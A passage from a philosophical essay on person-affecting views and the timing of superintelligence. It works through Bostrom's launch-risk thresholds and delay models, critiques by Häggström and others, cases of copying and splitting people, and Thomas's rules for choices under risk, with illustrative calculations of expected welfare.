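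These are real problems, but they are smaller than the dialogue makes them seem. A defender of the asymmetry can still create the child after hearing the offer, and only has to deny that there is a reason to do so. Choosing the button with 8 units also makes sense for someone who wants the existing person to gain, because that person would get the 8 but would never get the 10. But the defender does have to give up the appealing idea that a chance to do further good can never count against an act.

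The extended argument is weaker as a case for imposing sacrifices on others, because it concerns a person who chooses to suffer for their own child, whereas many of the people whom superintelligence might endanger would have had no say in building it. But the simpler argument also applies to benefits. Suppose that superintelligence would greatly benefit everyone alive, and that humanity would later have good reason to transfer those benefits to settlers, who could make much better use of them. Someone who relies on foresight to avoid Adelstein's conclusion would see little point in building superintelligence for the sake of present people unless they could ensure in advance that those people would keep the benefits.

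## What people alive today lose without superintelligence

A person-affecting view that gives no weight to settlers who never exist still gives full weight to the eight billion people already alive. Most of them will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might improve it enough for them to live for centuries. On this view, forgoing superintelligence could still be a very large loss if it takes away their best chance of a much longer life.

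### Speed and safety in Bostrom's 2003 paper

Bostrom made a version of this argument in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste. He asked what a utilitarian should do if their main obligations are to people who exist or will come to exist. He first assumed that nobody alive at the time could survive long enough to benefit from settling space. In that case, the roughly six billion people then alive would lose an average of about 40 years of life each if humanity went extinct. Bostrom considered this a large disaster, but comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else.

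Bostrom then argued that, given how often technological forecasts fail, it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within present lifetimes below about 1%. Someone who lived to see it might survive for billions of subjective years. A 1% chance of a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 that person would otherwise have. This assumes that extra time and resources keep making a life better. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than people with far less money, but he thought advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not diminish so quickly.

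On the total view, safety always comes before speed. On a person-affecting view, speed matters too, because even if humanity survives and settles the stars, nobody alive today will benefit if that takes too long. Someone who holds such a view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them. Bostrom didn't try to calculate the right balance in 2003.

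### The 97% threshold

Bostrom (2026) attempts the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day as things are.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If the annual risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which comes to about 1,400 years. Let x be the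 probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the annual risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. A life without superintelligence is then worth q₀/m₀ and a life after a successful launch q₁/m₁, so launching is better if:

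x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The threshold hardly depends on exactly how many centuries people would live. If they would live for another 770 years instead of 1,400, it is still 95%. It depends far more on whether superintelligence can stop ageing at all. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good, it rises to 67%.

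On these figures, a person-affecting view could count heavily against never building superintelligence. If launching it carried a 50% risk of killing everyone, the average person would still have 700 expected years of life with it and 40 without it. The average person would therefore lose 660 expected years if it were never launched, even though the calculation gives no weight to anyone who hasn't been born.

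### How long to wait

Humanity could also build superintelligence later, after more research on making it safe. To model this, Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a steady rate r. If people launch after t years, their average remaining life expectancy is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the formula gives these results:

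| Launch date | Risk at launch | Average remaining years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 50% | 700 |
| After 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| After 50 years | 4% | 414 |
| Never | – | 40 |

The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 32% in this example. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of success from about 68% to 70%, a proportional gain of a little over 2%, and about the same share of people would die during the year.

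Both slow and fast progress on safety favour short delays. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that people should launch superintelligence immediately at a risk of 50%. If it fell by half each year, the best delay would be just under four years, because most of the risk would soon be gone. Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress is moderate. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

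Bostrom then adds other considerations to the model. Each row below keeps the 50% initial risk and the 5% annual improvement:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same again, with diminishing returns to extra life | about 9 years | about 31% |

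Discounting, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later, favours waiting, since most of the extra centuries of life are far away while the danger of the launch is close. Better lives after the launch favour launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount, even infinitely good lives would not justify launching while the risk was above 52%, because a person who cared only about reaching that future would still want better odds. Diminishing returns mean that ten more years are worth less to someone who would live to 1,390 than to someone who would live to 30. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

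He concludes that these changes leave the basic result intact. That is roughly true of the best launch date, but much less true of the choice between launching now and never launching. A 3% annual discount works like an extra 3% annual risk of death, so a life expectancy of 40 years counts as about 18, and one of 1,400 years as about 33. If life after the launch is no better than life now, the threshold then falls from 97% to 44%, or to about 35% with diminishing returns as well. The case for accepting an enormous risk therefore depends heavily on giving full weight to years of life centuries away.

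In a more detailed version, Bostrom distinguishes the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first examine the real system and use it in their work. The best pause usually lasts months or a few years, and it can be worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing works better than setting a fixed date.

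### Why the old and the young should want different dates

In the example with a 50% initial risk, Bostrom's first timing formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty should want to wait about fifteen years. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier date. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of social policy do, therefore shortens the best delay for humanity as a whole.

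The view that seventy years make a full life, and that later years add little, would reverse this. Older people would have less to gain, while the young could lose years they would otherwise have had, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks this view appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which superintelligence might remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently valued their time a great deal even in poor health.

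The difference in interests could also turn a delay into a permanent refusal. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom mentions this as one way a temporary pause might never end. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military projects or less cooperative countries.

### What the model leaves out

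Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations, as well as the moral status of digital minds and other unusual considerations. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But some of what he leaves out matters even if only people now alive count.

The model has only two outcomes, a successful launch and universal death. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a launch that went wrong, which would make the gamble less deadly than he assumes. But a superintelligence, or a small group of people who controlled one, could keep others alive in misery and use life-extending medicine to prolong it. A person-affecting view would count all of that suffering. In the model, everyone also receives the benefits of a successful launch, although in reality a few people could keep them.

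A further omission is the chance that people will live much longer anyway. Bostrom does consider what would happen if death rates fell before the launch. If the rate of age-related decline dropped by 90% within five years, for example, waiting fifty years for safer AI would cost existing people less than ten years of waiting does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, or include that probability in the 97% threshold. Let c be the chance that people would reach a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence. The threshold becomes:

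x < (1 − c) × 97%

The threshold is 87% with a 10% chance and 49% with a 50% chance. Less capable AI might produce the breakthrough. Some people also hope that cryonics, which stores a body or brain at very low temperatures after death, will let future doctors revive them. Each of these possibilities reduces what people alive today would lose without superintelligence, although Bostrom reasonably expects new treatments to take a long time to pass clinical trials and reach most of the world.

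### A deal that kills 97% of humanity

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. The formula therefore treats these two deals as equally good:

- There is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years on average.
- It is certain that 97% of humanity dies and that the remaining 3% live for another 1,400 years on average.

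Both deals give the average person 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Yet almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably even worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because it will probably leave nobody alive. The same comparison is troubling for the more cautious models, since launching at a 32% risk of universal death has the same effect on life expectancy as killing about 2.6 billion people so that the rest can live for centuries.

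A defender can reply that the threshold marks only where life expectancy stops rising, and that other things matter too. There may be a moral difference between killing people chosen at random and allowing a technology to go ahead. The second deal also creates a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the first. These are good reasons to think the second deal is wrong in ways the first isn't, but much weaker reasons to think the first is acceptable, since launching a system with a known 32% chance of killing everyone is also something a few people would do to everyone else.

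### What people want besides longer lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today striking, because Bostrom's earlier work helped to inspire longtermism. He complains that Bostrom can in effect recommend haste and then disown the recommendation as only what one moral perspective implies. He also thinks that the calculation misrepresents what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks they would be more likely to find the question absurd.

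Häggström offers no survey to support this guess, but concern for others is clearly part of what many people want. Bostrom discusses this concern and expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Häggström notes that this covers only concern for people who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after them, and nothing obviously offsets that wish.

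Like the concerns that Scheffler describes, this wish belongs to people who already exist, so a person-affecting view can count it. Even a modest concern could make a large difference. In the example with a 50% initial risk, suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They could then wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. It is hard to know how strong the concern is, because people spend little on the distant future but also expect to have little influence over it. This concern supports a longer delay much more clearly than it supports never building superintelligence.

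Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A surgical patient normally agrees to the operation, but nobody has asked humanity whether it wants superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. One could answer that working out what serves people's interests is separate from deciding who should choose, and that the results could help people vote. That seems right, but the comparison with surgery makes it easy to overlook how many people would be put at risk against their will. A permanent ban raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it would impose a decision on old and sick people who would gladly take the risk.

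### Whether the far future matters to people alive now

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the distant future could matter more to some living people than the rest of this century. The view is "prudential" because it concerns what is good for a particular person. In its weak form, our actions affect someone's expected welfare mostly through what happens more than a hundred years from now. In its strong form, those distant effects far outweigh all others.

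Stopping ageing could be enough for the weak form. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume a constant 0.13% annual risk of death, about the rate for Americans aged 30, which gives a life expectancy of around 770 years. Of these, a person would expect to live about 94 in the next century and about 676 afterwards. Let q be the chance that anti-ageing treatment works for someone who would otherwise have 50 years left. The years after the next century then outweigh those within it if:

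676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

This is true if q is above about 8%. The strong form is far more demanding. Gustafsson and Kosonen take it to require at least 10,000 times as many expected years after the next century as within it. Even if the treatment were certain to work, people's annual risk of death would have to be one in a million or less. But a few extra centuries might give them time to benefit from better technologies. The most important of these is uploading, which means scanning someone's brain and simulating it on a computer.

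A simulation could run for an extremely long time, but that alone may not be worth much to the person it came from, because it may gradually lose its connection to them as it changes and forgets. Suppose that what matters in survival is a chain of psychological connections, and that each year's self keeps 99% of the connection to the year before. Each year then counts for less than the one before, and the total never exceeds the value of 99 ordinary years, however long the simulation runs. Length alone could support the strong form only if the simulation kept at least 99.9999% of the connection each year.

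Copying could avoid this limit. Gustafsson and Kosonen imagine someone who could have one simulation that lives for four years or two that live for three years each. They argue that the two are better for the person, using an intermediate case:

| Option | First copy | Second copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 4 years | – |
| An extra short-lived copy | 4 years | 1 year |
| Two equal copies | 3 years | 3 years |

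If the first copy gives the person what matters in survival, adding a second good life shouldn't make things worse for them. Moving from the second row to the third takes a year from one copy and gives the other copy two more years, which seems to be an improvement. So two copies with three years each are better than one with four. By repeating such steps, a person could do better still with vast numbers of copies, even if each had a life barely worth living. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this one-person version of the repugnant conclusion.

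Someone could resist the argument by averaging across copies, treating a division as a lottery over which copy the person will become. Two copies that each live three years would then be worth only three years. But the second row would be worth two and a half years, so the mere existence of an extra copy with a good life would make the person worse off. That is hard to believe if the copies never affect each other.

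Gustafsson and Kosonen admit that uploading may never work and that a simulation might not be conscious. Their argument requires only a small chance of success because the possible benefit is so large. People who distrust decisions based on tiny probabilities of enormous rewards may therefore reject it. If the argument is sound, however, even people who care only about themselves, their friends or people now alive have reason to focus on the far future. They should also be more willing to take risks with AI than longtermists who accept the total view, since faster progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time to help people alive today.

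The far future might also matter on a person-affecting view because of necessary people who aren't human. If there are civilisations in distant galaxies, we can't affect who is born there until a signal from Earth arrives, travelling at most at the speed of light. Everyone born there before then will exist whatever we choose. If they have learned to live for thousands or millions of years, many could still be alive when settlers or messages from Earth reach them. A person-affecting view would then give us a reason to shape our civilisation so that it treats them well, and our own descendants would matter only as a means to that end. The argument depends on long-lived aliens existing, and it doesn't clearly favour superintelligence, because an expanding civilisation could harm them as easily as help them.

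### One person who becomes many

The possibility of copying people creates a deeper problem for person-affecting views, which Thornley develops with the example of a woman called Anna. Surgeons can split her brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, would each have her memories and personality, and her stream of consciousness would continue in both. If she doesn't split, her life has welfare 80. If she does, she has 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 after it.

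Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are contingent people or count as Anna does. Suppose that both are contingent. On a hard view, it is wrong to create happy people if this makes those who exist anyway worse off. The split would then be wrong, because Anna's own welfare would fall from 80 to 70. But the split seems good for Anna. If the surgeons kept only the left half of her brain, she would have everything that matters in survival, with a wonderful life ahead. It is hard to see how keeping the right half too could turn this into a loss. We also can't count just one of the two as contingent, since the halves may be exactly alike.

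A compromise is to give the welfare of each half its normal weight. Thornley tests this with another set of options:

| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No split | 80 | – | – |
| Uneven split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Even split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven split seems better for Anna than no split, since she would have 100 with Lefty alone and Righty's good life takes nothing away from her. The even split seems better still, because Lefty loses 30 and Righty gains 50. But with half weights, the even split comes to only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so a hard view forbids it, even though it is best for the only person who would exist regardless of the choice and good for everyone else.

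Thornley concludes that a person-affecting view has to count Lefty and Righty fully, but then it faces the same problems as the total view. If it adds up welfare in the usual way, it can require people with wonderful lives to divide into huge numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. It can also require us to make a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another's suffering. And if people reproduced by dividing, it could require everyone alive to give up almost everything good in their lives for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a long future full of their successors.

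One reply is that these results are less troubling than the originals because the original people benefit from having successors. Thornley answers that this doesn't help the person whose suffering we ignore in order to copy someone else. He admits that he has no further argument about the long-shot sacrifice, but he doesn't find it much more acceptable to give up nearly everything for a tiny chance of success when the beneficiaries would be continuations of himself.

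If superintelligence made it possible to copy minds, this puzzle would become a practical one. Filling Bostrom's supercluster with 10³⁸ simulated people would take about 10²⁸ copies of each person now alive. If a person-affecting view fully counts each copy's good life as a benefit to the original person, it implies that forgoing that future would be an astronomical loss to existing people. On the same view, there would be no loss in failing to create 10³⁸ *new* people with equally good lives. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on whether the simulated people's minds began as copies of ours, especially once they had changed so much that they no longer remembered us.

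A defender can avoid this by denying that copies made from a scan continue anyone's life. Anna's successors each inherit half of her living brain, whereas a scan transfers only information. Some philosophers think that physical continuity is what matters in survival, which would make uploads new people. But then the defender can't count uploading as a way for present people to live longer, and present people's stake in superintelligence would depend on what it could do for their living brains and bodies. Gradually replacing a brain with artificial parts would be harder to classify, because the person's stream of consciousness might continue throughout, and the finished mind could then be copied like any other program.

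## Weighing the decision to forgo superintelligence under each view

Nobody deciding whether to build superintelligence would know whether it would lead to flourishing settlers, miserable settlers or human extinction. On the total view, the standard approach to this uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the total welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Thomas noticed that no existing theory of the procreation asymmetry had a plausible method for handling uncertainty, and tried to build one.

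### Why the asymmetry fits badly with expected value

To calculate an expected value, we need a number for each outcome. Thomas gives an example in which no numbers fit the judgements that believers in the asymmetry tend to make:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | – | – |
| B | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| C | 95 | 125 | 125 |

They would choose B over A, because B benefits Adam and adds only happy people. They would choose C over B, because the same people exist in both and are better off on average in C. So B must score higher than A, and C higher than B. But then C scores higher than A, which would require you to make Adam worse off to create Eve and Cain.

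Another approach is to apply expected value to people's complaints instead of to whole outcomes. Suppose that if you create Eve, her welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge, which is extremely unlikely. On the harm minimisation view, Eve has a complaint only if she ends up at −1. The expected complaint is tiny, but there is no complaint at all if you don't create her, so the rule implies that you must not create her. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule would forbid having children whenever doing so didn't affect anyone else's welfare.

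We could instead compare each person's expected welfare under each option, counting nonexistence as zero. But suppose you can either create Eve and give her and Adam welfare of 10 each, or give Adam 15 for certain and create Eve, also at 15, only if a coin lands on its edge. Eve's expected welfare is 10 under the first option and almost zero under the second, so the second seems to harm her by more than it benefits Adam. You would have to create Eve at Adam's expense, which the asymmetry was supposed to rule out.

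Looking only at how well off Eve would be if she existed is not enough to compare the options. Suppose one option makes it certain that she exists at a welfare level of −10, and another carries a minute risk that she exists at −11. Her welfare if she exists is higher under the first, but the first guarantees a miserable life, while the second almost certainly creates nobody.

Thomas tentatively proposes a more sensible standard, under which you ought not to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation, and you may, but need not, create people whose lives would be good in expectation. He then looks for a complete theory that meets this standard.

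### Three principles for risky choices

Thomas starts with principles about when two decisions should be treated alike:

- Personwise Supervenience: treat two decisions alike if each person has the same chance of every combination of results in both. A combination might be getting 10 under one option and 5 under the other. It doesn't matter which event, such as heads or tails, produces it.
- Statewise Supervenience: treat two decisions alike if, however the uncertainty turns out, the same number of people face each combination of results. It doesn't matter who those people are.
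- Scale Invariance: treat two decisions alike if one is just a larger copy of the other, with every person replaced by the same number of people in exactly the same position.

He proves that, for anyone who accepts all three, a theory of choices without uncertainty also determines what to do in risky cases. The proof covers choices with finitely many outcomes and probabilities that are fractions. To extend the risk-free rule to risky cases, we replace the number of people who face each combination of results with the expected number. If the risk-free rule is to maximise total welfare, for example, the risky version is to maximise expected total welfare.

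The principles also connect two questions that look separate. Consider again the group of three children with welfare levels of 10, 10 and −1, but suppose that each child is equally likely to be the unlucky one:

| | First possibility | Second possibility | Third possibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Whatever happens, two children get 10 and one gets −1, so by Statewise Supervenience it doesn't matter that we don't know which child will get −1. Each child has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. By Personwise Supervenience, we can correlate their outcomes so that all three always get the same result. Scale Invariance then lets us replace the three with a single child who faces those odds. So if you may not create the group because one child would have a slightly bad life, you also may not have a single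 child with a two-thirds chance of a good life and a one-third chance of a slightly bad one.

Statewise Supervenience is probably the most doubtful of the three. Suppose you can either arrange for Eve to exist at level 1 if a coin lands heads, or arrange for her to exist at level 10 if it lands tails. It would seem pointless to choose the first. Yet if you knew the coin would land heads, you would be choosing between Eve at 1 and nobody, and if you knew it would land tails, between nobody and Eve at 10. Either choice would be permissible in both cases. It is hard to see why not knowing should take away a permission you would have either way. Thomas is unsure what to say about this case. On a wide view, his principles require you to choose level 10.

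### The wide, hard rule

To complete the theory, Thomas needs a rule for choices between two options without uncertainty. He states four such rules because he leaves open whether to take a narrow or a wide view, and whether creating happy people can justify a cost to people who exist anyway. Suppose Adam can have 10 on his own, or 9 in a world where Eve and Cain also exist with 9 each. On a hard view, you must leave Adam with 10, while on a soft view you may choose either option.

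Many people find the hard verdict attractive. If you can either feed a starving child or create an extra happy one, surely you should feed the starving child. But suppose you can either give Eve a one-in-three chance of existing at level 10 or ensure that she exists at level 9. Both seem permissible. By Thomas's principles, we must treat this like the choice about Adam, Eve and Cain, so a hard view implies that you must choose the one-in-three chance. It is also puzzling that Eve's and Cain's happiness could justify creating a third person who is miserable, as Thomas thinks, but couldn't justify taking one unit from Adam.

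In a 2019 talk, Thomas called the combination of wide and hard probably the most popular type of view. The rule adds three things:

1. The difference in total welfare for necessary people.
2. The difference in total welfare for an equal number of contingent people under each option.
3. The total welfare of the excess contingent people in the larger population, but only if it is negative.

No particular people count as the excess. If one option would create 100 contingent people and the other 1,000, we compare 100 people at the first group's average with 100 at the second group's average. The other 900 count only if the second group's average is below zero. As a formula, where option 1 has at least as many contingent people as option 2:

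R = (L₁ − L₂) + n × (a₁ − a₂) + min(0, E)

L is the total welfare of necessary people, n is the number of contingent people under option 2, a is the average welfare of contingent people, and E is the total welfare of the excess people. You ought to choose option 1 if R is positive and option 2 if it is negative. Under uncertainty, L, n and E become expected values, and a becomes the expected total welfare of contingent people divided by their expected number.

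Because the rule uses averages, happy contingent people can make up for miserable ones. It also avoids the fragility of Meacham's theory, because making a tiny share of the settlers worse off hardly moves the average.

### What the four rules imply about extinction

Thomas tests his rules on a choice about the long-term future. Under the status quo, humanity will probably have a great future of 10²⁰ good lives. There are also small, equal chances of extinction and of a drab future, which would have just as many people but lives barely worth living on average. We could replace either extinction or the drab future with a great one, but this would leave people alive now somewhat worse off. Thomas assumes that the drab future would include many miserable people, whose expected suffering exceeds the loss to present people.

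When all three options are available, none of the four rules permits the status quo. The two hard rules require us to replace the drab future, while the two soft rules permit us to do either that or prevent extinction. When the only options are preventing extinction and keeping the status quo, the hard rules forbid preventing extinction because it makes present people worse off, and the soft rules permit either.

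Under these theories, the long-term future still matters a great deal, but mostly because of how good or bad people's lives will be. In his talk, Thomas said that a great many views support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. The conclusion depends, however, on his assumption about misery in the drab future. He also mentions another version of the narrow, hard rule that would require the status quo, though he tentatively rejects it.

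### An illustrative comparison

The figures in this example are invented to show how the views work, and nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose that if humanity forgoes superintelligence, the eight billion people alive today get 40 more units of welfare each, and 10¹¹ later people live at level 50. If humanity builds it, there are three possibilities:

| Result of building | Probability | Each living person gains | Later people |
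| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 80% | 1,400 | 10¹⁶ at +1,000 |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | None |
| Misery | 10% | 0 | 10¹⁶ at −1,000 |

If a unit is a year of good life, 40 and 1,400 match Bostrom's life-expectancy figures. All of the later people are contingent.

Forgoing superintelligence gives the living 8 × 10⁹ × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ units. Building it gives them an expected 8 × 10⁹ × 1,120 = 8.96 × 10¹², a gain of 8.64 × 10¹². The total view also counts later people, whose expected total is 7 × 10¹⁸ if humanity builds superintelligence and 5 × 10¹² if it doesn't. The gain to the living is about a millionth of the gain to later people, and the total view strongly favours building.

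On Thomas's wide, hard rule, the expected number of later people if humanity builds is 9 × 10¹⁵, and their average welfare is 7 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 9 × 10¹⁵, or about 778. The calculation is then:

| | Forgo | Build | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive today | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 8.96 × 10¹² | 8.64 × 10¹² |
| 10¹¹ later people | 5 × 10¹² | 7.78 × 10¹³ | 7.28 × 10¹³ |
| Excess later people | – | Positive, so ignored | 0 |

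The sum is about 8.1 × 10¹³ in favour of building. The total view also favours building, but by a far larger margin.

The harm minimisation view implies the opposite, because it doesn't allow offsetting. The miserable settlers' expected suffering is 10% of 10¹⁹, or 10¹⁸ units, which is more than 100,000 times the gain to people alive now. If we keep the risk of extinction at 10% and divide the other 90% between flourishing and misery, this view favours building only if the chance of misery is below about one in a million. Even if the miserable future were impossible, the view would favour forgoing if about one settler in a million in the flourishing future lived at −1,000.

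Neutrality can also take the form of incomparability. We can model this by calculating the result at every critical level from zero upwards and calling one option better only if it comes out ahead at all of them. In the example, building comes out ahead at critical levels below about 778 and behind at higher ones, so neither option is better. This kind of view does fit with expected value, as Thomas points out, but it has the drawback of greediness.

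On Benatar's view, later people matter only through the harm each suffers by coming into existence, and the example doesn't specify how large that harm is. But building would create 90,000 times as many people in expectation. If existence harms them by more than about a thousandth of a unit each on average, the total harm exceeds what the living gain.

The next table shows how the verdicts change with the chance of misery, keeping the risk of extinction at 10%:

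| View | Misery: one in ten million | Misery: 10% | Misery: 46% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | Build | Build | Forgo |
| Necessary people only | Build | Build | Build |
| Wide, hard | Build | Build | Forgo |
| Wide, soft | Build | Build | Forgo |
| Narrow, hard | Build | Build | Forgo |
| Narrow, soft | Build | Either | Forgo |
| Neutrality as incomparability | Neither is better | Neither is better | Forgoing is better |
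| Harm minimisation (no offsetting) | Build | Forgo | Forgo |
| Benatar's view | Forgo | Forgo | Forgo |

Above a 45% chance of misery, the later people's lives are bad on average, and the wide, hard rule abruptly switches from favouring building superintelligence to favouring forgoing it. At 44%, the rule favours building it by about 2 × 10¹² units, because the excess people are happy on average and so count for nothing. At 46%, they are unhappy on average and all count, so the rule favours forgoing it by about 2 × 10¹⁷ units.

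In the middle column, whether a view accepts offsetting matters more than whether it accepts the asymmetry. The wide, hard rule and the harm minimisation view both include the asymmetry, so neither counts the happiness of excess people as a reason to build. They differ on whether that happiness can make up for the chance of misery. The total view does not include the asymmetry but gives the same verdict as the wide, hard rule. The narrow, soft rule permits either option because the settlers' happiness can cancel the case against building but can't add a case for it. Thomas finds this rule the most natural in theory.

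Offsetting doesn't decide the outcome in every version of the example. Suppose superintelligence couldn't extend anyone's life, so that the living would get 40 units if all went well and nothing otherwise. They would then lose by building it, so the narrow, hard rule would favour forgoing it. The wide rules would still favour building it, because later people would be much better off. If lives were also equally good on average in both futures, the wide, hard rule would favour forgoing it too, and the wide, soft rule would permit either choice.

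### Extinction under the wide, hard rule

The wide, hard rule also has a disturbing implication in this example. Suppose building superintelligence had a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, and that if humanity survived, flourishing would still be eight times as likely as misery. The expected number of later people would be 10¹², still more than the 10¹¹ who would exist if humanity forwent superintelligence, and their average would still be 778. The rule therefore favours building by about 7 × 10¹³ units, even though everyone now alive would almost certainly be killed.

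With these figures, the person-affecting rule favours building if the chance of survival is above about one in 23 million, while the total view requires a chance of about one in 1.5 million. The person-affecting rule is more tolerant of extinction because it leaves out the happiness of the 10¹¹ people who would have lived on Earth, once they outnumber the expected settlers. Someone who counts only necessary people would reject the gamble unless the chance of flourishing was above about 3%.

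This result comes from treating a small chance of a vast population as equivalent to the certainty of a smaller one. It is a larger version of the puzzle about Eve and the coin, in which people who would exist in one situation replace people who would exist in another. Someone who finds the result unacceptable has good reason to doubt Statewise Supervenience or to take a narrow view.

### Whether refusing to offset is plausible

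People who reject offsetting can point out that happiness in one life does nothing for someone who is miserable in another, so the miserable settlers go uncompensated. But on Thomas's principles, anyone who rejects offsetting between people must also deny that a child's chance of a good life can offset its chance of a bad one, and it would then be wrong for almost anyone to have children. He takes this as an argument that offsetting is at least roughly right.

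One reply is that the two kinds of risk differ. A child who turns out to be miserable might have turned out happy, so taking the risk could have been in that child's interest. The risk of creating miserable settlers could not have been in those settlers' interest, because the flourishing future would have contained different people. This is a strong reply, and anyone who accepts it can allow parents to take ordinary risks while still refusing to offset the settlers' misery.

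Thomas's answer draws on work by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Whether the same person exists in two possible futures can depend on how we pick people out. If we pick someone out as "the first child born on the new colony", that child exists in both futures, happy in one and miserable in the other. Thomas admits that this move looks suspicious, but argues that it is hard to explain which ways of picking people out are legitimate. This poses some difficulty for the reply. Still, many people will be more confident that the two risks differ than that all descriptions of a person are equally good.

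If later people's good lives can't offset the bad ones, Holtug's argument for extinction also applies again, even when the losses to the living count against extinction. Suppose 7% of the 10¹¹ later people on Earth would live at −50. Their suffering would total 3.5 × 10¹¹ units, more than the 3.2 × 10¹¹ units of welfare that the living have left to enjoy. Without offsetting, it would be better if everyone died tomorrow, even though 93% of the later people would have had good lives. Few people who would forgo superintelligence to prevent misery would accept that conclusion.

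A moderate position allows happiness to offset misery but gives misery more weight. In the original example, the settlers' expected happiness is eight times their expected misery, so the total view and the wide, hard rule still favour building unless a unit of misery counts at least about eight times as much as a unit of happiness. The average ratios of 1.5 to three in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues would leave the verdict unchanged, but the ratio of roughly 100 to one in their button studies would reverse it. This position seems much easier to defend than refusing to offset at all, but its verdict depends heavily on a weight that nobody knows how to set.

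### Problems with a third option

A real decision would involve more options than building and forgoing, such as building later or in a different way. To handle these, Thomas's 2019 paper combines his rules with the beatpath method. In the version he published in 2022, an option is permissible if no other option ought to be chosen over it in a straight choice. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, object to this version with the following case:

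| Option | George | Jane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 101 | 0 |
| 3 | −100 | 202 |

You ought to choose option 2 over option 1, because it is one unit better for George. You ought to choose option 3 over option 2, because Jane gains 202 and George loses 201. Between options 1 and 3, either is permissible, since Jane's good life offsets George's loss. Option 3 is the only option not ruled out by another, so the chance to make George one unit better off has made it obligatory to ruin his life. A hard rule combined with the beatpath method avoids this result, because under a hard rule Jane's happiness can't offset a loss to George.

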